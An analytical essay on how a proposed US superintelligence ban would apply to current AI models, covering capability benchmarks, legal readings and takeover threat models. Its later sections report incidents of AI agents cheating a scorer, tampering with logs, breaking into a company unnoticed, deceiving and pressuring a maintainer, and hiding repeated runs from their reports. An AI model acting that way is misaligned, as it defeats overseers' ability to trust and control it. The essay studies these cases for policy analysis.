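A developer deciding whether to publish a model would have to predict what other people will do with it. Tests help to some extent. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied downloadable models, expected government testing of leading models to help officials anticipate the risks and capabilities of models with widely available weights. But testers can only try methods they know.

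### Who has built the banned system?

The meaning of "easily" determines who is responsible as well as which systems are covered. Suppose a company publishes a model slightly below the human level, and an outsider raises it above that level with a week of training. The outsider has developed a system that "exhibits" the capabilities. If the week's work counts as easy, the company has also broken the law, and would have done so even if no one had modified the model, because the model was artificial superintelligence from the start. If the work was hard, only the outsider has built a banned system.

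The bill's state-of-mind requirement may soften this. Reason reports that the introduced bill's criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations. Recklessness ordinarily means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. A company would be at serious risk of conviction if it published weights after its own tests showed that a little more training would take them past the bill's threshold. It would have a good defense if it tested carefully and missed a method invented a year later. The September 3 summary's penalty for attempts to "circumvent" the ban would fit a developer that deliberately left the last step to its customers.

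S. 2938 is more explicit about people who modify AI systems. According to the text at ETO AGORA, its definition of a developer includes a person who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, and its definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source one. Both the original company and the modifier could therefore have duties, though the bill doesn't define how much modification is substantial.

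Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for the most capable class of models is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission reasoned that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks, so the modifier should be responsible for assessing them.

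By that measure the modifications described above are tiny. R1-Zero, at 3.6%, is far below a third, and s1 is close to zero. New tools and better prompts use no training compute. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and called it forward-looking. The criterion would be a poor guide to whether a system can easily reach the human level, because the modifications that need the least compute, which are the ones the clause is about, would never count. It also has a much milder purpose, which is to determine who must document a model and manage its risks or face a fine, whereas the clause in the September 3 summary could help send someone to prison.

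California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took an approach closer to that of the Sanders-Casar clause. It would have required the developer of a very large model to take reasonable care over later versions too, including those that other people had fine-tuned or combined with other software. Responsibility would have passed to the person modifying the model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

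When a model is first published abroad, the person who modifies it may be the only one US prosecutors can reach. An American who downloaded a Chinese model and trained it past the human level would be developing a banned system on any reading of the bill. Someone who ran the original unchanged might be deploying one, if it could easily be modified to reach that level. Reason reports that the introduced bill also forbids possessing systems with a precursor characteristic, so keeping a copy of their weights on a hard drive could be illegal.

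## Whether ChatGPT and other current models meet the first test

ChatGPT almost certainly meets the first test in the September 3 summary if "human" means a typical adult. If it means a professional, lawyers could argue either side. If it means the best person in each field, ChatGPT doesn't meet the test. The September 23 text, as reporters describe it, sets a higher standard but doesn't clearly exempt ChatGPT.

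The answers should be much the same for ChatGPT's main competitors. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which paying ChatGPT customers can use, tied for first place in October with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied slightly behind them. Newer versions such as Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since, so the results below probably understate what the best public models can do.

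### An argument that the ban already covers them

On the September 3 wording, the argument that today's chatbots would be illegal is short:

1. The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
2. "Human" performance means the performance of a typical adult.
3. Current models match or exceed typical adults across a broad range of domains or tasks.
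4. Therefore, the ban covers current models.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks ChatGPT would stay legal has to reject one of the premises. The description of the ban comes directly from the summary. The published wording leaves open whether "human" means a typical adult, which is a legal choice. Tests can support or refute the claim that current models match typical adults.

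Hardly anyone still tests leading models against typical adults. Test designers want questions that distinguish one model from another, and an ordinary person would now score close to zero on most of those. Most of the evidence therefore compares models with specialists, and readers have to infer how the models compare with everyone else. For example, a model that produces acceptable architectural drawings one time in six is a bad architect, but almost any adult chosen at random would do much worse.

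### Where current models match or beat people

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It also helped solve long-standing open problems. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) mentions an improved result on the gaps between prime numbers. Few professional mathematicians could do as well, and a typical adult could not begin to solve such problems. But these results all fall within a single domain, mathematics.

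Astra does a wide range of other tasks. In OpenAI's demonstrations, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Axios lists other abilities OpenAI advertises, such as laying out a printed circuit board, animating a car's transmission and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Companies pick demonstrations that work, so these examples are better evidence of what Astra attempts than of how often it succeeds.

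Models can also complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. The newsletter Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Twelve hours is a day and a half of office work, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Completing half of these tasks is impressive compared with a typical adult, who would complete few of them in any amount of time, but less so compared with a professional, who would complete nearly all of them.

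The recent ARC-AGI-3 test measures whether a model can reason its way through unfamiliar situations, which ordinary people are good at. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Astra scored 66% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with a more elaborate set of tools. OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said in a statement published by OpenAI that Astra used its steps more efficiently than humans on 96% of the levels. Models have also improved at games. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

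These results weaken an argument that would help OpenAI, that models only repeat what they absorbed in training and so lack the general human ability to learn. The argument still has some force because ARC-AGI-3 only tests learning the rules of a puzzle in an hour, which is different from learning a job over a year.

### A comparison with 24 experts

The most careful comparison between current models and skilled people is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well models choose experiments in AI research, separately from how well they write code. It uses eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and assigned at least two to each task.

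Each human or model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for everyone. An attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing the model and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier would be 2.

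Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was very probably better than the experts at this. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been slightly worse. An average Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, including computing, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary. If "performance" covers cost as well as quality, Opus 5.5 is far ahead.

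The experts were professionals, not the world's leading researchers. Because 24 people were split across eight tasks, the "best expert" on each task was on average the best of three. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that a program could score each attempt quickly and reliably, which is seldom possible in real research. When they hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That comparison is a little unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

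The models also had some bad research habits. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature, but by the same classification, none of the experts' submissions had one either.

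### Where they fall short of professionals

Current models look less capable when tested on paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center, uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports that they agree 94.4% of the time.

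The index includes 240 projects, worth a combined $144,000. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 16.1% of them, or about 39. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index appeared eight months earlier.

A system as good as professionals would score 50% or slightly more, because if two equally good freelancers did the same projects, evaluators would judge each one's work at least as good as the other's about that often. A score of 16.1% is far below that. However, the fields that the Center names are mostly visual or technical, and the models would probably have scored higher on a similar index of letters, translations and summaries.

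Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary office work by trying to automate its own. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it would apply to an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each satisfying 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had handed it in.

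A careful beginner might have caught some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's charts to imitate, but it made a chart that was too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work requiring judgment.

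The list of tasks is slightly biased against the models, though. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes the list good for tracking progress but poor for counting how many professional tasks AI can already do.

Models have done worst at inventing things. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and told them to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. It compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model improves by learning from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's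 achieved none.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report barely mentioned these repeated runs, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye then tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, but neither model could fully match it.

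The two studies set very different standards for AI research, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the expert comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn asked for the best result within a small budget, and a good combination of known methods was enough to win. Owen and Bye asked for something as good as a technique that a human team had already found to work and published. Most professional researchers would probably fail that too if given one attempt and a fixed budget, so it is closer to a test against the best humans than against typical researchers.

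### What the failures imply about typical adults

These failures are weak evidence against the claim that current models match typical adults, because the studies show models doing worse than professionals and published researchers. A randomly chosen adult would complete very few of the freelance projects to a client's satisfaction, would not satisfy 65% of Epoch's requirements, and would make no progress on inventing a training technique.

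Refuting the claim would require a long list of mental tasks at which ordinary people still beat the models. There are some such tasks. Most people would suspect their own mistake if a fifth of their results came back blank. They also remember what a colleague told them last month without special software, get better at a job by doing it, and can read the mood of a room. But the September 3 wording requires only "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that does worse than people at all of these can still match typical adults at writing, arithmetic, translation, programming, law, medicine, tax, planning a trip, using a spreadsheet and solving unfamiliar puzzles, which is a broad range in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

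The argument's factual premise is true, so whether ChatGPT is legal under the September 3 summary depends on the legal premise, that "human" means a typical adult. OpenAI's lawyers would do better to dispute that premise than to deny what ChatGPT can do.

If the September 23 text does require a system to exceed people in "most domains or tasks", that is one more argument that current models meet the test. On a list of school and university subjects, they beat typical adults in well over half. The answer is less certain if one weights tasks by the hours people spend on them. Much of working life consists of dealing with other people in person, keeping track of a situation over months and noticing when something has gone wrong. But a large and growing part of it happens on a screen, and models have improved quickly at using computers. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,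 told reporters Astra can fill out forms and get through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed".

### Whole projects and single tasks

The size of a task matters under a professional standard, because a project consists of many tasks and one bad step can spoil it. Fable 5 failed at 84% of freelance projects but could still do most of the tasks within them to a professional standard. Suppose that every project has ten steps, that a client rejects the work if any step falls short, and that failures are independent. An agent that did 83% of the steps to a professional standard would then succeed on only 16% of the projects, which is about Fable 5's actual score.

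Real projects are less tidy than this example, and the agent's true success rate on single steps is unknown. Still, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer could use the same result to argue opposite sides. The prosecutor would count steps and say that the model matches professionals at most tasks, while the defense would count projects and say that it fails at five out of six. The published wording doesn't favor either count. Lawyers could dispute Epoch's results in the same way, since the two best models met about two-thirds of the requirements but passed none of the tasks.

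A prosecutor could also argue that current models fall under the September 3 summary because it covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. Tools alone raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 66% to 99.9%. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, they estimated that it became 1.38 times as efficient, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. The change raised the cost of a run by 53%, but users can afford much more thinking when a model costs about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

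The same clause covers refusals. The version of Astra that ordinary customers get refuses advanced cybersecurity work, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and a developer can usually train the refusal away cheaply. Under the September 3 wording, a company could not make a capable model legal by training it to refuse. If the September 23 text has dropped the clause, a company might argue that its product does not "exhibit" what it refuses to do. That argument wouldn't help ChatGPT much, because it refuses only a small share of requests.

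### What developers and researchers say

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence. He said about its timing, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", Axios reported.

If Brockman is right about AGI in the usual sense of the term, Astra is about as capable as people across most cognitive work. It then meets the first test in the September 3 summary on nearly any reading of "human", unless the word means the best experts. But Brockman also used the term very loosely. According to Android Authority, he called AGI more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and did not declare on OpenAI's behalf that Astra had achieved it. Forlini notes that OpenAI once defined AGI in terms of doing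 economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The freelance results count against Brockman's claim by that standard, although they predate Astra.

US courts generally allow prosecutors to use statements by a company's officers as evidence against the company, so a jury might well hear about the briefing if OpenAI kept selling Astra after the bill became law. It wouldn't be strong evidence, since Brockman was giving an opinion about a word that the bill doesn't use. More likely, executives would stop making such remarks, because claiming to have built AGI, which is good publicity today, could come close to admitting a crime under the Act.

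Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. An intern at OpenAI knows far more about AI than a typical adult but less than an experienced researcher, so his comparison roughly agrees with the test results. However, it covers only one line of work, and Brown works for the company that sells the model.

Outside researchers disagree more about the implications of the models' capabilities than about the capabilities themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is among the more alarmed. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic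 had probably already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Owen and Bye, however, wrote in October that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". Both can be right, because a team of researchers with very capable assistants can work twice as fast even if the assistants would achieve little alone. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge proposed experiments, cites an assessment of four leading AI companies in which METR saw no sign that the companies depended on agents to choose research directions or allocate money. The first test is whether the system itself matches people, so a large speedup under human direction is only indirect evidence that it does. Like the freelance projects, the speedup is better evidence for single tasks than for whole jobs.

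### What the sponsors say about existing products

The September 3 summary does not name any products. Sanders and Casar have not said publicly whether ChatGPT would meet their definition, and their remarks suggest different answers.

Sanders usually speaks of superintelligence as something that does not exist yet. In a post on X that Axios quoted, he described it as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" and able to operate beyond human control. No current model is smarter than every human at everything, so this description would not cover ChatGPT. It is also much narrower than the one in the summary his office published the same day. Sanders objects to letting the companies make their products "even more advanced", which suggests that he wants to stop future models rather than recall current ones.

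Casar has come closer to saying that the ban should reach existing systems. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he said that in four years the world had gone from the first ChatGPT to "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and that Congress "should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". Together, these statements imply that some models already belong under a ban. He may have meant the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face rather than ChatGPT, and loss of control isn't part of the first test in any case. Three weeks later, Casar assured reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That would be true even if the bill covered ChatGPT, because it would still allow systems such as spam filters and chess programs.

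Judges tend to give press statements little weight, and none if the text is clear. The bill does not make clear what "human" means, so a defendant such as OpenAI would certainly quote Sanders's phrase about a mind smarter than any human, though the phrase would help more if it were in the bill.

### Verdicts under each reading

If the standard is a typical adult, current models meet the test in the September 3 summary and probably the one in the September 23 text. If the standard is professionals in each field, it is unclear whether they meet the September 3 test, because they match professionals at programming, mathematics, data analysis and choosing experiments, but fail at most complete projects in other fields. To meet the September 23 test, they would have to beat professionals at more than half of all tasks, which only the most generous way of counting tasks could support.

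Current models are exempt under either version if they are compared with the best person in each field. They may be near that level in mathematics and some kinds of cybersecurity, but those fields are not a broad range. The result changes if "human" means the most capable single person, because ChatGPT would outperform even a brilliant physicist at contract law, dermatology, accounting and Portuguese.

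These conclusions may change. Fable 5's score on the freelance projects was more than six times the best score of eight months earlier, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The conclusion under the professional standard is the most likely to change, perhaps before Congress could pass a bill. A model that falls outside the permanent ban could still face the temporary pause, which depends on the amount of computing used in training, not on a comparison with people.

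| Meaning of "human" | September 3 summary: matches or exceeds across a broad range | September 23 text, as reported: exceeds in most domains or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Meets the test | Probably meets it |
| A professional in each field | Arguable | Probably does not |
| The best person in each field | Does not | Does not |
| The most capable single person | Probably meets it | Arguable |

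## The second test: the ability to disempower humanity

Under the second test, an AI system can count as artificial superintelligence because of the harm it could cause, even if it does worse than people at most things. In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar apply this test to systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" humanity's disempowerment, and give overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. Cappelletti and Stan report that the September 23 text adds humanity's destruction to the test, but neither mentions the example about the US government.

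No public AI model seems close to being able to disempower humanity. The loose word "undermining" in the September 3 summary is the only part of the test that might cover current models.

### Ability, planning and execution

The test depends on what a system can do, whatever the system or its owner intends. A system that could overthrow the world's governments on command would be illegal even if it were perfectly obedient and its owner had no wish to give the command. Training a sufficiently powerful system to behave well would not make it legal. This is harsh on careful developers, but nobody can reliably check a model's goals, and a thief could retrain an obedient model for other purposes.

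The second test doesn't specify who would hold power after humanity is disempowered. An obedient AI system that a general could use to take over the world should count, because nearly everyone would lose power and "humanity" more naturally means people in general. A defense lawyer could still argue that humans were in charge, since a few people would gain power.

The second test covers only systems that can both plan and execute. It excludes a chatbot that can write a convincing strategy for world conquest but can't carry it out. It also excludes an automatic launch system for a large nuclear arsenal, which could kill hundreds of millions of people but follows a fixed procedure and plans nothing.

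The word "sufficient" doesn't specify how likely success must be. A system with an even chance of disempowering humanity would surely qualify, but it is unclear whether one with a 1-in-1,000 chance would. In ordinary English, an ability is sufficient if it is enough to do the job, which suggests that success has to be likely. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, and no regulator would accept that risk from a power plant. The odds also depend on humanity's defenses. If governments improved their network security, a system that once met the test might stop meeting it without any change to the system itself.

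The wording doesn't require general intelligence. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post about the bill, points out that a system could meet the second test without meeting the first. This is correct in principle, but taking power from people who resist would require persuasion, hacking, logistics, managing money and recovering when the plan goes wrong. A system that could do all this would be fairly general, so a really narrow system will rarely meet the second test.

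### Takeover, gradual decline and extinction

The September 3 summary does not define "disempowerment", and no press report mentions a definition in the later text. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the word for a condition in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Humanity could reach that condition suddenly or slowly, and the second test applies very differently to the two cases.

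In a sudden takeover, an AI system, or many copies of one, seizes control of important computers, money and weapons before people can organize a response. The words "plan and execute" describe this well, because the AI carries out a plan.

A gradual loss of influence might involve no plan at all. Kulveit and colleagues observe that wages make up about 60% of the US economy's output and that consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have to serve people to some extent. AI could remove that need step by step:

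1. Companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors that have already done so.
2. People earn less from work, so they have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

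For a while, people might be richer than ever, living on investments or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can barely afford necessities.

No single system would have planned or carried out this process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as "not caused by a single agent". An accounting program that replaces ten thousand bookkeepers contributes slightly to the process but has no ability to disempower humanity. The second test therefore misses the systems that would cause gradual disempowerment, even though the bill also refers to disempowerment. The first test fills much of this gap, because the process depends on AI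 that can compete with people in almost every job, and such AI would match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the gradual process would go so smoothly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that new technologies usually provoke. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organize, but argued that economic pressure would also weaken the political means of resisting. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gives each side some support, because two lawmakers have proposed stopping the technology long before it has displaced most workers, but their bill has little chance of passing.

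Extinction would also end human influence, and the reported addition of "destruction" makes clear that extinction counts. "Destruction" might also cover a collapse of civilization with some survivors, since no report mentions a minimum number of deaths.

Either way, the harm has to affect humanity as a whole. Roll Call reports that Sanders worries about an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, but a system that could cause nothing worse than another Chernobyl would not meet the second test. According to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026), a draft AI bill from Anthropic sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage.

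*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, proposes a scale that divides loss of control into Deviation, Bounded and Strict. It reserves Strict for events that are permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The second test concerns systems able to cause an event at or near the Strict end of the scale.

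### Overthrowing or undermining the US government

The September 3 summary gives overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example of disempowering humanity, which could lower this threshold considerably. On a narrow reading, a system that can attack the government qualifies only if the attack would help it disempower humanity. On a broad reading, the ability to overthrow or undermine the government is enough by itself.

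"Undermine" can mean just to weaken. In that sense, a hacker who leaks diplomatic cables undermines the government, and so does a program that floods an agency with fake public comments. Under this broad reading, a lot of ordinary software would count as artificial superintelligence.

The narrow reading is better. The words "including by" follow "the disempowerment of humanity" and describe how it might happen. In *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber Co.* (1941), the Supreme Court treated "including" as normally introducing an illustration of a general principle. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so the fall of their government would not in itself disempower humanity. In its press release of the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described systems with "the capacity to overthrow human governments", in the plural, and did not mention merely undermining them.

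Even under the narrow reading, the example of overthrowing a government would help clarify what counts as disempowerment. A defendant might argue that people are disempowered only if they lose control of their daily lives, for instance through enslavement. The example suggests that losing political control is enough, even if everyone keeps their home and job.

### A pathogen designer, a propaganda system and a locked server

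Ganglani suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen "would arguably qualify" under the second test. Ganglani paraphrases the test as covering AI "capable of causing human extinction or catastrophic destruction", which leaves out the requirement to plan and execute. If a model could design a virus that would kill most of humanity but had no other skills, people would still have to plan and carry out the attack by obtaining the materials, growing the virus and releasing it in many places. The model would supply only the design.

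However, depending on human helpers doesn't always exempt a system. If an AI system hired laboratory workers online, lied to them about the purpose of their work and coordinated the release, it would be executing the plan through them. The exemption depends on whether the system directs the operation or only answers questions for the people who do.

The pathogen designer would still be dangerous. Sanders's office warned that AI-designed bioweapons could kill tens of millions of people. The September 23 text deals with such tools separately, in its list of warning signs.

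A propaganda system that can sway an election better illustrates the trouble with "undermining". In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes. A system that persuaded 269 of his Florida voters to switch to Al Gore would have changed who governed the United States, and plenty of advertising software could probably do that. This would not disempower humanity, since voters could remove the new president four years later. But if the system worked by deceiving voters, a prosecutor using the broad reading could say that it undermined the government. Without the phrase about undermining, a propaganda system would qualify only if it could do something much harder, such as persuading people around the world to give up power permanently.

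The last example is a model that could outwit everyone but can't execute anything because it runs on a locked server with no internet connection, tools or money. Whether it has "sufficient capabilities" depends on whether the phrase refers to its skills alone or also to its opportunities. The ban on development supports counting skills alone, because otherwise a company could legally build such a model and break the law only by connecting it to a network.

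The September 3 summary could support the opposite reading. The phrase "can easily be modified" appears only in the first test, so a court might infer that the second test applies to systems as they are. A sensible compromise would be to judge a model with the tools it would ordinarily receive, plus whatever it could obtain for itself. Under that approach, a model on a locked server would meet the test if it could persuade an engineer to connect it.

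### The objection that such a ban acts too late

A year before the bill appeared, a lawyer posting on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, criticized proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argued that a rule defined only by its final outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, and that "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". Other laws can apply earlier. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and a US exporter can break the law by supplying restricted software without a license, regardless of intent.

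Nuclear agreements are the lawyer's main model. They use measurable quantities rather than prohibiting "whatever weapons might end humanity". Examples include 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. An inspector can weigh plutonium long before anyone has built a bomb.

Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to the second test, because the test is about the ability to disempower humanity, which a system could have without ever using. A company would break the law as soon as it had built such a system, even if the system never harmed anyone. Criminal law often works this way. Possessing a homemade bomb, for example, is a crime whether or not it explodes. The lawyer also feared that companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business, but that is less of a problem under this bill because executives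 could go to prison.

The objection is much stronger as a point about evidence. Nobody can work out what a model is able to do by inspecting its parameters, the way an expert can estimate a bomb's power from its contents. If the only convincing proof that a system could overthrow governments were an attempt to do so, the ban would in practice come too late, even though its wording allows earlier action. The lawyer proposes prohibiting more specific abilities that lead towards catastrophe, such as the ability to self-copy without help or to deceive systematically. Congress could also shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a very capable system could not disempower humanity. Officials could then act early, but they would also block many harmless systems, because it is hard to prove that a system lacks an ability.

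### Measuring the ability without using it

Testers have to rely on experiments to find out whether an AI system could disempower humanity. Engineers can calculate the load at which a bridge would collapse because they have a good theory of how steel behaves, but no comparable theory exists for AI models. Testers can't safely experiment with a takeover, but they can divide it into parts and test each part in a simulation. A takeover by software would require a system to break into well-defended computers, obtain money, deceive people, keep copies of itself running and avoid detection while following a plan for weeks or months.

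These tests are better at showing that a system can't disempower humanity than at showing that it can. A system that can't do something every takeover would require, such as surviving an organized effort to shut it down, does not meet the second test, however good it is at everything else. But a system that passes all of these tests might still fail to combine its abilities, and a simulation can't reproduce the response of armies, police forces and eight billion people.

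If a system fails to show this ability in a test, that shows it lacks the ability only if the system performed as well as it could and the testers knew how to draw out its abilities. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and testers may not have found the right tools or training. More realistic tests can also do real damage more easily, and one test in July 2026 had effects outside the test environment.

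Reason (2025) reported that the evaluation program in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would collect data on the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios and other incidents, and assess AI systems' potential to reach superintelligence. The second test, however, depends on ability rather than likelihood, so it would cover a well-behaved system that could escape human control even if it were very unlikely to do so.

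### The July 2026 incidents

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed several of the abilities that a takeover would require. OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems when they used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

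In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Hundreds of agents worked together on a shared goal, broke into a real company and escaped notice for days, which is much more than a chatbot writing about a takeover. But their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and they attacked one company to do it. They also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. To disempower humanity, they would have had to keep going after people noticed them and fought back, and the incident provides no evidence that they could.

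The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. The institute said no harm had resulted.

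Mythos 5 tried to achieve its goal by deceiving a real person. This is relevant to the requirement to "execute" because a system with no body would have to do many things through people. However, the attempt targeted one software maintainer, which is far from humanity as a whole, and it did no damage.

When the institute later reran the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models did attack less often, but their outputs also more often stated that they were being tested, which may explain the better behavior. These results concern willingness to attack. A model that does not attack may be just as capable as one that does, and the Act's second test covers both.

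Neither incident came close to Strict on the Apollo Research scale. Prosecutors therefore couldn't rely on the incidents alone, though falling short of Strict would be a poor defense in court if a system could have done far more than it did.

### Assessments of the risk, and where current models stand

The most useful evidence about the limits of AI agents comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission or control. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, judging by their means, motives and opportunities, but that they lacked the means to protect it well against a company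 actively trying to shut it down.

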